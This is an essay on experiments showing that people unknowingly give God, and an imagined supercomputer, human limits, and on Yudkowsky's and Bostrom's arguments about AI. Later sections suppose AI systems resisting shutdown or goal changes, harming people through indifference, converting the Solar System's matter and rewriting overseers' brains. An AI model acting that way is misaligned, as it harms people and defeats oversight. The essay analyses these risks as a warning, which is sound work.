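Participants answered 86.2 per cent of the base items correctly, but only 38.8 per cent of the God items. On the other 61.2 per cent of the God items, they "remembered" human limits that the stories had never mentioned. Their accuracy on the God items was significantly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

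A tendency to say "yes" when unsure would have lowered the God score more than the base score, because "yes" was always wrong for God items, but it can explain only part of the gap. An accuracy of 86.2 per cent on 44 base items means about six mistakes per student. Even if all of them were wrong "yes" answers, the students accepted only about six of the 23 false base statements, or 26 per cent, compared with 61 per cent of the false statements about God.

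The God items may also have been harder because they required finer distinctions. Barrett and Keil replied that, if so, students who did well on the base items should also have done well on the God items, but the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.092, where 1 is a perfect match). A sample of 18 people could easily hide a moderate correlation, however, which weakens this reply. Their better evidence came from changing the main character while keeping the stories nearly the same.

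### Uncomp

In the stories, God listens to birds, enjoys the smell of cooking and pushes rocks. Such language might make any character seem human, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how people think about God. To test this, Barrett and Keil gave 15 other students the same stories with a computer called Uncomp in God's place, without telling them that the study was about God. In these versions, people called to Uncomp instead of praying, and Uncomp helped a United Nations delegate, rather than an angel, with a crossword puzzle.

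The students first heard a description of Uncomp, which was read to them twice. In the description, Uncomp is a supercomputer in the year 4093 that the United Nations built to help keep the peace and do good. It consists of pairs of stationary microscopic disks that cover every square centimetre of the Earth. One disk in each pair is a sensor with rough equivalents of sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch. The sensors also detect heat, chemical activity and electrical activity, including the brain's, so Uncomp can read minds. The other disk gives off electromagnetic and antigravity emissions that can move any object from a distance and affect how people think and feel.

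Uncomp has no central processor, so it has no particular location. It runs independently all the time and can do many things in many places at once. It also has "a program for ethics and a program for emotions", which run throughout the network. Students who expected Uncomp to have feelings or a conscience would therefore have been following the description, but the scored items did not test for either.

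Barrett and Keil gave the students a seven-question quiz to check that they had understood. Fourteen of the 15 got everything right, and the other made one mistake, which the experimenter corrected.

The Uncomp group scored 49.1 per cent on the items that had been about God, compared with 38.8 per cent for the God group. Barrett and Keil left out two items about Uncomp's location because the description had implicitly answered them. On the base items, the Uncomp group scored slightly lower, 81.5 per cent against 86.2.

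To allow for differences in memory, Barrett and Keil divided each student's accuracy on the God items by the same student's accuracy on the base items. Suppose a student gets 11 of the 22 God items right, which is 50 per cent, and 40 of the 44 base items, which is 90.9 per cent. The adjusted score is:

0.500 / 0.909 = 0.55

This student did 55 per cent as well on the God items as one would expect from his memory for the other facts. The calculation treats base accuracy as the best that anyone could be expected to achieve on the God items. The average adjusted score was 59.9 per cent for Uncomp and 45.1 per cent for God. (Dividing the Uncomp group's two averages gives 60.2 per cent, a slightly different figure, because Barrett and Keil adjusted each student's score before averaging.)

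A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 40 trials. The Uncomp group also did better on 15 of the 20 items and worse on only four. So the wording of the stories cannot fully explain why students gave God human limits. The adjustment does make the gap look larger, raising it from about 10 percentage points to about 15.

Students still anthropomorphised Uncomp much more than their quiz results would suggest. Some remembered it moving, although they had correctly answered shortly before that it couldn't move. Barrett and Keil thought the most likely explanation was that the idea of Uncomp was too new and complicated to apply while listening to a story, so students fell back on a humanlike character, which was easier to think about. They also considered that students might have gradually changed their idea of Uncomp as they heard the stories and statements, or might have found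 a physical object with such powers hard to accept.

Some of the mistakes may have a simpler cause, because Uncomp has sensors that work roughly like eyes and ears. A student who remembered it hearing a call for help was making a reasonable inference from the description. The same inference about God would be more doubtful. This does not explain why any student remembered Uncomp moving, but it makes 49.1 per cent an uncertain measure of how far the students misunderstood the machine.

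### Reflecting on God first

Early in the study, Barrett and Keil noticed that students who filled in the questionnaire before hearing the stories seemed to do better on the God items. They tested this with the last 15 students, who spent ten minutes answering five questions about God before the stories. One question asked whether God could prevent a flood, work on a crossword puzzle and listen to a thousand people's prayers at the same time.

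Students who had first written about God's powers scored 47.3 per cent on the God items, still less than half but higher than the 38.8 per cent scored by those who had not. They did better on 15 of the 22 items and worse on five, and their memory for the base items was no different. Barrett and Keil concluded that the students' own ideas about God affected how they understood the stories, since thinking about those ideas would otherwise have made no difference.

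Individual scores varied widely around the average. One student, asked whether God needs senses, wrote "I wouldn't limit God to our 5 senses" and went on to answer 90.9 per cent of the God items correctly. Another, who had never given such matters much thought, got 54.5 per cent. A third answered only "See above question/answer" and got 27.3 per cent. Some students openly professed belief in a very humanlike God, and Barrett and Keil suspected that the questions made them anthropomorphise even more.

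### Reading with the text in view

The first study depended on memory, so students might have understood the stories correctly and distorted them only later. In the second, Barrett and Keil gave 81 students printed copies of the stories and unlimited time. The students could reread any passage before answering and change their answers afterwards.

Barrett and Keil divided the participants into five groups. One read stories about God without further instructions, and another read the same stories after being asked to think of God as "radically different from a human". A third group first rated how much they agreed with statements about God's powers, and could use their ratings during the task. A fourth read about Superman.

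The last group read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings from another dimension. Mog has no location, no limits on its senses or attention, and no trouble separating one sound from another. Beebo also has no location, can do any number of tasks at once, and can affect both people's thoughts and physical objects. Swek can read minds and know what is happening without using its senses, and can have a location if it wishes. The students could consult these descriptions whenever they liked. Barrett and Keil divided the powers among three characters to make them easier to remember, and used the same powers in the third group's ratings.

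| Main character | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mog, Beebo and Swek, with descriptions to consult | 0.925 |
| God, after rating God's powers | 0.766 |
| God, with no further instructions | 0.622 |
| God, imagined as radically different from a human | 0.559 |
| Superman | 0.461 |

The students who read about Mog, Beebo and Swek made few mistakes and did significantly better than every other group. Their unadjusted accuracy was 85.6 per cent on the God items and 92.6 per cent on the base items, a difference of only about one and a half God items. Some missed base items but no God items, so their adjusted scores were above 1. The stories therefore do not force people to imagine a character with human limits.

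The effect for God persisted even when students could see the text. The group that read about him without further instructions scored 0.622, not significantly better than the score of the students who relied on memory in the first study. This makes it unlikely that the students had understood the stories correctly and distorted them only afterwards.

Telling students to think of God as radically different from a human did not help either. If anything, they did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance. The instruction did not specify how God differed from a human, whereas the descriptions of the invented beings listed particular powers.

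Barrett and Keil gave particular weight to the comparison between the third group, which was asked about God, and the students who read about the invented beings Mog, Beebo and Swek. Both groups had considered the same list of powers, and most students in the third group accepted that God had them. Ten of the 15 whose answers counted agreed with at least six of the seven important statements. Yet the third group did worse than the students who read about the invented beings, and students who agreed with more of the statements did not reliably score higher. Barrett and Keil took this as strong evidence that students were using a humanlike idea of God that they already had. However, the students who read about the invented beings had descriptions that stated what the characters could do, while the third group had only its own answers to questions about God.

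Barrett and Keil also wrote that students treated God no differently from Superman unless they had completed the ratings first. This overstates the result. God scored 0.622 and Superman 0.461, and with about 16 people in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The comparison does show that even readers who have time and the printed text may remember things about Superman that the stories never mention.

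### Telling the stories again

The statements might have suggested human limits that the students would not have thought of on their own, so in the third study Barrett and Keil dropped the statements and asked 13 new students to rewrite four of the stories in their own words. The students could see the originals and could add or omit details to make the meaning clear.

Most of the 52 retellings stayed close to the original, but 26 added something that implied God had a human limit. Only two added anything to make clear that God had no such limits. Four contained other factual errors. Twelve of the 13 students gave God a human limit at least once. Two people scored the retellings independently and agreed 94.9 per cent of the time.

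Several students wrote that God could not hear the birds over the jet. In another story, a broken sewer fills a restaurant with a stench, and the chef complains that he can no longer smell his cooking. One student's version had both God and the chef unable to enjoy the meal. Another student commented that the drowning-boy story "suggests that God cannot listen to more than one prayer at a time", and compared God to Santa Claus, who gets to every house in one night. The oddest retellings came from a student who turned God into a homeless man, the president of a major corporation and a local aborigine, but called God "an unthinkable force" in another story.

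Nobody had prompted these additions with a statement, so a habit of answering "yes" cannot explain them. The stories may still have encouraged some of them. In the jet story, God listens to the jet until its engines stop and then finishes listening to the birds, so a reader could reasonably suppose that he had stopped listening to the birds in between.

### What Barrett and Keil concluded

Barrett and Keil concluded that people have at least two ideas of God, which may be incompatible. They use one when stating their beliefs and another when following a story. The two ideas are partly connected, because reflecting on theology affected how students understood the stories. Barrett and Keil also raised the more radical possibility that some students might have only the idea of a humanlike God, and use theological language in formal settings without being able to imagine what it describes.

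If so, people might read stories about God in the Bible in the same way, despite their professed beliefs. The results also made Barrett and Keil doubt the usual account of how children's ideas of God develop, in which a concrete, humanlike God gives way to an abstract one by adolescence. Children may instead keep the humanlike idea and get better at suppressing it when they have to give a theological answer.

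Barrett and Keil acknowledged several limits. The stories assumed a God who takes part in the world, so people who do not think of God that way might respond differently. The students were too few and too varied in religion for a comparison between faiths, though there was no obvious difference between believers and nonbelievers. The overall pattern of results fitted a humanlike God better than the God of the theologians, but the design could not establish which human properties people give God. In their abstract, Barrett and Keil wrote that students distorted the stories "without any awareness of doing so". This is a natural reading of the results, but they described no procedure for asking the students whether they had noticed.

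The Uncomp results suggested that people anthropomorphise characters other than God when they follow stories, but Barrett and Keil did not know which ones. People might anthropomorphise every being that has intentions, or only those they understand poorly, as Caporael had proposed.

They also considered why the limits were human ones. We may intuitively think of a mind as doing one thing at a time, and of an object as being in one place and having to travel to reach another. A story about God is easier to follow if he fits both ideas. On this view, Boyer's theory would apply to the God of everyday thought, who is a person with a few unusual powers, even if not to the God of theology.

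In Guthrie's theory, people use a human model as the starting point for anything unfamiliar, so the theory explains the results without a separate reason for comparing God with humans. But Barrett and Keil noted that its premise, that anthropomorphism is a general and fundamental bias, was still "in need of empirical support".

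## Whether the God-concept experiments show a general bias about AI

Yudkowsky wanted evidence about computers, so the 15 students who heard about Uncomp mattered more to him than all those who heard about God. In the 2006 draft of his chapter, he described the "key result" as people picturing events as if an AI were humanlike even when they consciously believe it is unlike a human, though they don't picture it as quite as humanlike as God. He called anthropomorphic bias "insidious" because people fall into it without meaning to or noticing, even "in the face of apparent knowledge".

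His argument about AI works only if people anthropomorphise without realising it, do so with AIs, and do so when predicting what an AI will *want*. The last condition matters because he was worried about researchers who wrongly expect a machine to be friendly. Barrett and Keil's experiments support these three claims to very different degrees.

### What the Uncomp result supports

Yudkowsky's reading has considerable support. Some students passed a quiz on Uncomp's properties and, just afterwards, remembered it as moving. Barrett and Keil's preferred explanation, that the machine was too new and complicated to keep in mind during a story, also supports his reading. A real superintelligence would be new and complicated too, and people often think about one by imagining a series of events.

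Barrett and Keil warned that Uncomp "cannot be a proper substitute for God" because it is a physical thing with physical mechanisms. This limits what the Uncomp group can show about religion, but it matters little for Yudkowsky's argument because he was interested in computers.

The small number of students is also less of a problem than it seems. Suppose the Uncomp scores varied as much as those of the first God group, which had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 14.9 percentage points. The margin of error on the Uncomp average, at the usual 95 per cent level, would be:

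2.14 × 14.9 / √15 = 8.2

The true average would then lie between about 41 and 57 per cent, far below the 81.5 per cent that the same students scored on the ordinary facts of the stories. But all the students heard about the same imaginary machine in the same set of stories, so the result might differ for another machine.

Yudkowsky's word "believe" is harder to defend. The quiz showed only that the students understood a paragraph about an imaginary machine, which they had no reason to think existed. An engineer who has worked on a system for years knows it much better than these students knew Uncomp.

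It is also unclear how many of the mistakes involved giving Uncomp specifically human traits. Westh pointed out that some of the limits in the scored statements, such as being in a particular place or doing one task at a time, apply equally well to physical objects and to living things in general. A student who remembered Uncomp finishing one job before starting another might have been picturing an ordinary computer, which would be closer to mechanomorphism. But picturing a computer does not explain why anybody remembered Uncomp moving. Barrett and Keil reported the group's accuracy as a single average, so we can't separate the two kinds of mistake.

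Yudkowsky's account leaves out the students who read about the invented beings Mog, Beebo and Swek and made almost no humanlike mistakes. Unlike the Uncomp group, they could consult printed descriptions and take their time. The Uncomp group's low score might therefore reflect a persistent bias or just the difficulty of remembering a complicated paragraph.

Barrett and Keil thought that slow reading had given students time to correct their first impressions of the Mog stories. They did not take the result to show that people could learn to follow such stories easily at normal speed. Someone writing a book chapter about AI also has that time, but his situation differs from that of the Mog readers because he has no reliable description of a future AI to consult.

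The omitted evidence gives some support to Yudkowsky's own advice to reason from the makeup of a particular mind. The list of properties given to the Mog readers seems to have worked better than a general instruction to think of God as nonhuman.

### How much the stories contribute

Barrett and Keil's experiments influenced scholars of religion, who often attributed the results to "cognitive pressure". Boyer, for example, argued that people give the theological answer when they can monitor themselves and the humanlike one when they need an answer fast. Westh objected that students made similar mistakes when they could read at their own pace. He also doubted that stories are harder to process than theology, since four-year-olds tell stories without being taught, while people learn to discuss abstract ideas late, if at all.

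Westh thought the students were simply competent users of language, responding to verbs such as "listen" and "enjoy", which imply a certain kind of being. Keil's own earlier research had shown how much children infer from a single word. A preschooler who hears that "the Wug is asleep" will assume a Wug can also be hungry or stupid, but not that someone wrote it or that it lasts two minutes.

On this view, the students weighed all the clues about what kind of character they were reading about, and a description of Mog was a stronger clue than a question about God's powers. Westh proposed testing his explanation by running the experiment with two versions of the stories, one without the suggestive wording. He expected fewer mistakes with the neutral version but thought the story form itself would still encourage some.

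He also gave examples of gods whom people describe differently in different genres. In Babylonian and Assyrian ritual, the god Girra was literally fire, but in stories he was a person. The Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania have myths in which their god lives among men and hymns that identify him with the sky or the earth, but they take neither literally when they reflect on theology.

If Westh is right, Yudkowsky can still say that people will anthropomorphise AI when they think about it through stories, which would fit his complaints about *The Matrix*. But he attributed the bias to the way brains predict other minds, while under Westh's explanation it comes partly from storytelling. A forecaster who reasons from a technical design might therefore avoid much of it.

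### Human assumptions beneath religious beliefs

Other psychologists have looked for the same conflict without using stories. In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) asked Christians to judge, as quickly and accurately as they could, whether statements about God were true or false according to theology. For some statements, such as "God has beliefs that are true", theology and ordinary assumptions about people give the same answer. For others they conflict. "God has beliefs that are false" would be true of any person, but Christian doctrine denies it of God. Barlev and colleagues reasoned that if believers build their idea of God on their idea of a person, they should make more mistakes on the conflicting statements and answer them more slowly.

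This happened with 127 people recruited online. Their accuracy results for statements about God's mind and for statements about his physical nature were each more than 300 times as likely if the conflict had an effect as if it had none. Barlev and colleagues then registered their predictions and repeated the experiment with 19 students in Hawaii.

| Statements about God | Correct when theology and intuition agree | Correct when they conflict |
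|---|---|---|
| His mind | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| His physical nature | 94.9% | 90.0% |

A third experiment, with 219 people, produced the same pattern for Jesus and for the Holy Spirit, whom Christians tend to describe as the least personlike member of the Trinity. In a fourth, with 69 people, Barlev and colleagues replaced "God" with "my priest" in most of the statements to check whether the wording had caused the pattern. The extra mistakes and delays disappeared, as expected for statements about an actual person.

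These experiments provide better evidence than the stories did that people can still assume God is humanlike while professing otherwise. They also suggest that these assumptions are much weaker than Barrett and Keil's figures imply. Even when theology and intuition conflicted, the Hawaiian students were right about nine times in ten, whereas the students who heard the stories accepted most of the false statements about God. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Barlev and colleagues left out anyone who did no better than chance. But one would expect such a gap if the stories had caused many of the earlier mistakes.

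Brain scans are harder to interpret. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2015), in *How Children and Adults Represent God's Mind*, agreed that the 1996 stories might have primed readers to think of God as human, and described an experiment that avoided this problem. In a scanner, Danish Christians prayed in their own words, recited the Lord's Prayer, recited a nursery rhyme and told Santa Claus what they wanted. The brain areas that people use to think about human minds were most active during personal prayer. Heiphetz and colleagues took this as a sign that people unconsciously see God's mind as humanlike. But Christians openly believe that God has a mind and listens to them, so the scans may only reflect beliefs that the worshippers would have acknowledged.

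In *Anthropomorphism or Preparedness* (2003), Barrett and Rebekah Richert questioned the traditional view that children first imagine God as a big superhuman in the sky. They thought that young children might assume every mind has extraordinary knowledge, and have to learn that human minds are limited. In one experiment, an experimenter showed children a cracker box that turned out to contain rocks. Five-year-olds thought that a person who had not looked inside was more likely than God to expect crackers.

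Later experiments mostly went against this idea. The children in the cracker-box experiment themselves knew about the rocks, but when three- and four-year-olds did not know an answer, they often said that God did not know it either. When asked why God would know something, three-year-olds often mentioned that they knew it themselves. Many preschoolers said that even Ms. Smart, a character who knew "everything about everything", did not know a child's birthday. These children used their own minds as a guide to someone else's, much as Yudkowsky thought adults do with AI.

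Heiphetz and colleagues suggested that adults start from a human mind and adjust too little, as people do when they estimate an unknown number from a familiar one. They noted that few experiments had examined when people start from a human mind.

There is good evidence that people make anthropomorphic assumptions involuntarily, even against their stated beliefs. It is less certain that they do so without noticing. Someone who answers slowly may well have noticed the conflict, and we can't tell from a reaction time or a false memory whether they did.

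### When people treat a machine as human

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory in *On seeing human* explains why anthropomorphism varies so much. Part of the explanation is that knowledge about humans comes to mind easily. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that people reason about an unfamiliar thing from the most accessible information, which skews their conclusions towards human traits. A slight resemblance to humans can be enough to start this process. According to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, an account of Epley's research, eyes or a voice make people more likely to anthropomorphise an object.

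The rest of the explanation is motivation. People want to understand and predict things, a motive psychologists call *effectance*, and they want company. In one experiment, people whom researchers had made more aware of their loneliness saw vaguely humanlike robots as markedly more human.

The theory supports opposite predictions about people who write about superintelligence. They badly want to predict something they have never seen, which should make them more likely to anthropomorphise, but they may also know a lot about computers. *Seeing Minds in Others*, a paper on robots, notes that people tend to explain a machine by its intentions when they are uncertain and have no better explanation, for example because they know little about computers. Experts who have a better explanation should have less need to explain a machine in human terms, at least when they understand that machine.

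People also differ in how much they anthropomorphise. *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God* (Shaman, Saide and Richert, 2018) describes Waytz and others' questionnaire, which measures how much someone anthropomorphises animals and technology. A person's score tends to stay stable over time, and people with higher scores put more trust in computers and robots. People also differ in how much they anthropomorphise God. In *Theories of God* (2018), Shtulman and Rattner questioned 275 adults and found that those who gave God more human properties also understood other religious ideas, such as Heaven and Hell, more concretely.

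People do anthropomorphise AI, and Uncomp is no longer the main evidence for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes users who treat a chatbot as they would a friend or a trusted expert. But the tendency depends on the person, the machine and the situation. Yudkowsky may be right that the brain will go on producing humanlike predictions about anything called an "intelligence", but the research gives no reason to expect those predictions to be equally strong, or equally hard to resist, in everyone.

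### What people expect a machine to want

A student could get every scored statement about Uncomp right and still expect it to resent an insult, because none of the statements were about what Uncomp wanted. People who imagine an AI as being in one place may also imagine it wanting revenge, but showing this would take separate evidence.

Studies of the opinions people attribute to God bear more closely on this question. Heiphetz and colleagues describe experiments by Epley and others in which people's own views on matters such as abortion and same-sex marriage matched the views they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people. In another study, liberal Christians thought that Jesus would be even more liberal than they were if he were alive today, and conservative Christians thought he would be even more conservative than they were.

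Attributing one's own views to God looks like the projection that Yudkowsky described, but believers have a special reason for it. If you think abortion is wrong and that God is never mistaken, you have to conclude that God thinks abortion is wrong. The same reasoning could mislead people about AI if they expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to be right about morality. Yudkowsky reported making this mistake when he was younger.

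It also matters whether people give God a mind or a specifically *human* mind. In three studies for *Attributes of God* (2016), Shtulman and Lindeman asked Christians and Hindus which human properties God could have. People chose psychological properties more often than bodily ones, and in two of the studies they did so faster and more confidently. Shtulman and Lindeman concluded that people give God a mind by default and a body only after further thought. (Barlev and colleagues disagree about the body, because they found that people struggle to think of God without one.)

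The psychological properties in those studies included beliefs, desires and intentions, which an animal might also have. Religious people attributed more of these properties to God. Shaman and colleagues asked 341 people about properties that would distinguish humans from an all-knowing God, such as being able to forget. On these questions, people who were more religious described God's mind as less human.

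Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would have goals, so expecting it to have them is not necessarily the mistake he described. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, a paper on robots, connects the habit of explaining machines by their goals with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. You can predict a chess program this way without supposing that it is proud of winning. People make the mistake Yudkowsky described when they add human goals that they have no reason to expect.

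Psychologists have tested which motives people see in ordinary machines, and in some cases people see fewer than they would in a human. *Bad News Send an AI Good News Send a Human* (Garvey and colleagues, 2022) found that customers who got a worse offer than expected were more satisfied and more likely to buy when it came from an AI than from a person. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a human. Garvey and colleagues explained both results by saying that customers see weaker intentions in an AI, so they thought it was neither selfish when it made a bad offer nor generous when it made a good one.

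These customers did not assume that the machine had a salesman's motives. But people responded better to a generous offer from a more humanlike robot, because they thought it had stronger intentions. If this extends beyond sales, people might see few motives in plain software and many more in a machine with a face.

Studies conflict on whether people see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, including one group of participants who were technology workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, mainly because they were less likely to think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies,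 with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing.

The second result fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis well, since people who see sexism in a hiring program are attributing a human motive to it. But this result is hard to reconcile with the first, and together the two give little support to any simple rule about how people judge machines. Both also concern how people judge existing software's past actions, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about how people predict what a far more capable AI would do.

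*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked about future AI more directly. Both groups leaned towards thinking that AIs with subjective experience, meaning some kind of inner life, would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it. Their average answers were close to neutral on whether such AIs would be able to behave more morally. Some respondents may have imagined a machine that suffers and wants revenge, as in a film. Others may have had a better reason, such as a worry that people would hesitate to switch off a machine that could suffer, but the ratings don't show which reasons respondents had.

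The claim that people expect human *goals* from an advanced AI is therefore the least well supported of the three, although Yudkowsky's argument depends on it most. His correspondents gave him many examples of this mistake, but they chose to write to him and may not be typical. Experiments on shopping and hiring do not show how common the mistake is.

Barrett and Keil's method could be adapted to test for a general bias about AI. Researchers could describe a machine that has no program for emotions and whose only goal is to keep a reservoir full, then tell a story in which an engineer insults it and later tries to switch it off. Readers would then be asked whether the story said that the machine was offended or that it wanted to be free. Falsely remembering that the machine tried to stay on would not count as evidence of the bias, because it cannot fill the reservoir when it is off.

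## The claim that AI would neither hate nor love us, and the replies to it

A machine whose only goal is to keep a reservoir full has a reason to resist an engineer who comes to switch it off, even if it cannot be offended. Yudkowsky made the same point on a much larger scale in the best-known sentence of his 2008 chapter, writing that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it may have another use for your atoms.

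The sentence comes late in the chapter, in a section on what a powerful AI might do for people or to them. Yudkowsky began the section by warning that each added detail makes a forecast less likely, although people often find the more detailed story more convincing. He then gave a fairly detailed scenario himself, in which an AI runs a million times as fast as a human brain. It would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds, so it would look for a faster way to act on the outside world. Yudkowsky suggested molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He imagined the AI obtaining it in about a week, or 19,500 years of its own time. The AI could then rearrange all the matter in the Solar System and would not need robot armies or blackmail.

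He wrote that this would be fatal for us if the AI did not take into account what the rearrangement would do to living things and people. The famous sentence comes immediately afterwards. In context, it describes an AI that has almost unlimited physical power and no goal that refers to us, and quoting it alone leaves out both conditions.

### From indifference to harm

This *indifference claim* has two parts. The first is that an AI will feel neither affection nor malice towards us unless something gives it those feelings. This follows from the diagnosis of anthropomorphism, and Yudkowsky's argument about complex adaptations supports it. The second is that the AI may destroy us anyway, which the diagnosis does not support. Something without feelings towards us may be harmless, as a pocket calculator is. It may also affect us anyway, as natural selection does, and Yudkowsky remarked elsewhere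 in the chapter that natural selection will not leave us alone.

To get from indifference to harm, we need to know what the AI wants and what it can get. Suppose that using the matter in our bodies and surroundings would advance its goals by an amount *g*, and that taking this matter would cost it *c*. Taking it would also do people an amount of harm *h*, to which the AI gives a weight *w*. The AI will take the matter if:

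g > c + wh

An AI that loves us has a large, positive *w*, while one that hates us has a negative *w* and so might attack even at a loss to its other goals. The critique of anthropomorphism gives us a reason to expect *w* to be zero by default, which reduces the condition to *g* > *c*, but it gives us no information about *g* or *c*.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had already counted turning the whole Solar System into computers or machinery as a convergent subgoal, because more computing or physical power would help an AI fulfil many different goals at least slightly better. He admitted that the gain from converting everything might be extremely small. But even a tiny gain is enough if the AI's goals take no account of what it destroys and the conversion takes almost no effort. He expected the conversion to be easy because of his nanotechnology scenario. An AI that had to fight for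 the Earth's matter, or buy it, might decide differently.

Yudkowsky himself used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for arguments that go from what an AI could do to what it will do without considering its motives. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could make enormous cheesecakes and concludes that the future will be full of them. The statement that an AI *can* use your atoms is also about ability, and it becomes a prediction only if the AI has a goal that your atoms would serve.

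### The traffic controller and the Riemann hypothesis

A footnote in *Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI that controls a city's traffic. A Friendly controller would prevent traffic jams because people want to arrive on time, and would help them only if this did not come at someone else's expense. A controller that valued only free-flowing traffic would lack this context and might run over pedestrians to speed up the cars. Yudkowsky stressed that it would be "an ordinary, everyday traffic controller" to whom it had never occurred that running people over was bad, rather than a fanatic who thought traffic mattered more than pedestrians. He thought this lack of context was extremely dangerous even in an AI that could never become more than a traffic controller.

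Yudkowsky already had the idea of harm through indifference in 2001. Yet in the same document he described "Devil's Contract" scenarios, in which an AI grants a wish in a disastrous way, as mostly anthropomorphic. One of his examples was an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and kills everyone by turning the Solar System into computing material. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* suggests that this example may have come from Marvin Minsky.

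These positions are compatible, because the figure Yudkowsky considered anthropomorphic was the Devil, who, like the djinn, twists a wish out of resentment. But he qualified his claim with "mostly", and he thought some of the better speculations gave the AI an unforeseen tendency that was not human.

His own analysis treated the Riemann case as a "subgoal stomp", an error in which an AI, without malice, pursues a means so destructively that it ruins the end. He saw two ways this could happen.

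A Friendly AI might take on the problem as a favour to someone and fail to foresee that its method would kill that person. Yudkowsky compared this mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks. No AI can work out every consequence of its actions, so it needs a quick way to tell which actions deserve more thought. People know at once that they should think harder before dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window than before opening a bottle of Coke. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could check how many grams of matter a plan would affect. He also thought that an AI intelligent enough to convert the Solar System would be able to tell that doing so was unfriendly.

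Alternatively, programmers might make solving the Riemann hypothesis the AI's only supergoal. People who want a proof need somebody to report it to, and do not want it badly enough to kill six billion people. An AI with only that goal would lack these limits. Thinking further ahead would not help, because killing everyone would not be a mistake by its own standards. The traffic controller has the same defect, since its makers gave it as a final goal something they wanted as a means. In 2001 Yudkowsky did not think a competent builder would do this with the Riemann hypothesis, and wrote that it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

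### Well-meaning builders

By 2006 he no longer thought that causing a catastrophe required stupidity, and he wrote in the draft of the chapter that the people responsible for huge catastrophes "need not be evil, nor even unusually stupid". His example was the first communists, who sincerely expected their revolution to make people happier. Someone who programmed an AI to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system, would be repeating the mistake in the Riemann case. The AI might discover that the system made people miserable, but it would have no reason to abandon it, because its programmers had made the system its goal and left out the happiness they expected the system to bring. Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness was also well-intentioned, since he was trying to make AI safe.

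Yudkowsky also became less confident that people would get a warning. In 2001 he had called non-malicious mistakes some of the least terrifying failures. He expected an AI to learn from each mistake and make fewer as it became more intelligent, and he expected people to see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged its Friendliness. In the chapter, however, the AI that values smiles seems to work well until it is powerful enough to fail disastrously, possibly with no smaller failures first.

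He still thought that programmers might be able to write code that cared whether they had written the wrong code. Programmers jokingly call this kind of instruction DWIM, or "Do What I Mean". But somebody would have to design it, and a bad version could be dangerous too. If it told the AI to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied.

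The contrast with 2001 is only partial. Yudkowsky's 2001 reassurance applied only to mistakes by the AI's own standards, which it would want to correct. He had also described a "Nightmare Scenario", in which an innocent error ruins a young AI's goals unnoticed and shows itself only when the AI can hide the problem. The logic of the indifference claim therefore changed very little between 2001 and 2008, but his opinion of the people who would build AI, including himself, did change. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that his 2001 self had not said "Stop" even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, mainly because he hated to give up saying he was ready to start coding.

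### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012) soon gave philosophers a more careful version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. The paper begins with a section called "Avoiding anthropomorphism", in which he quotes Yudkowsky's story of the monster and the torn dress. He adds that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but if you saw their brains side by side, you might not be able to tell whose was whose.

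Bostrom thought an AI's motives could be even less human than an alien's. An alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, and a social alien might resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thought an AI like this would be easier to build than one with human values.

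His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent agent could therefore have the final goal of counting grains of sand, even if some philosophers would call that goal irrational.

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain intermediate aims are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent that wants to affect the future usually has a reason to keep existing and to prevent anyone from changing its final goals.

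Bostrom gave separate arguments for the two statements that Yudkowsky had combined in one sentence. In terms of the inequality, orthogonality means that intelligence alone does not guarantee a positive *w*, while convergence gives a general reason to expect that more resources, and so a higher *g*, will be useful to an AI. Both theses are more cautious than Yudkowsky's sentence. Orthogonality is about which minds are possible, and a sand-counter may be possible even if nobody ever builds one. Convergence is about what many agents will do, and Bostrom allowed for exceptions.

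One exception is relevant to whether an AI could become loyal. If potential partners will not make deals with an agent they cannot trust, the agent may have a reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and to let them verify the change. This qualifies Yudkowsky's view that friendship that outlasts its usefulness is not a convergent subgoal. But the reason applies only if the agent still needs partners and they can inspect its goals.

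Bostrom also did not rule out human motives in a superintelligence. He thought people might predict its goals from what competent designers had intended, or from a particular person's motives if engineers had copied that person's brain into a computer. He was warning against expecting human motives without a cause, such as a copied brain.

### Whether fear of AI is anthropomorphic too

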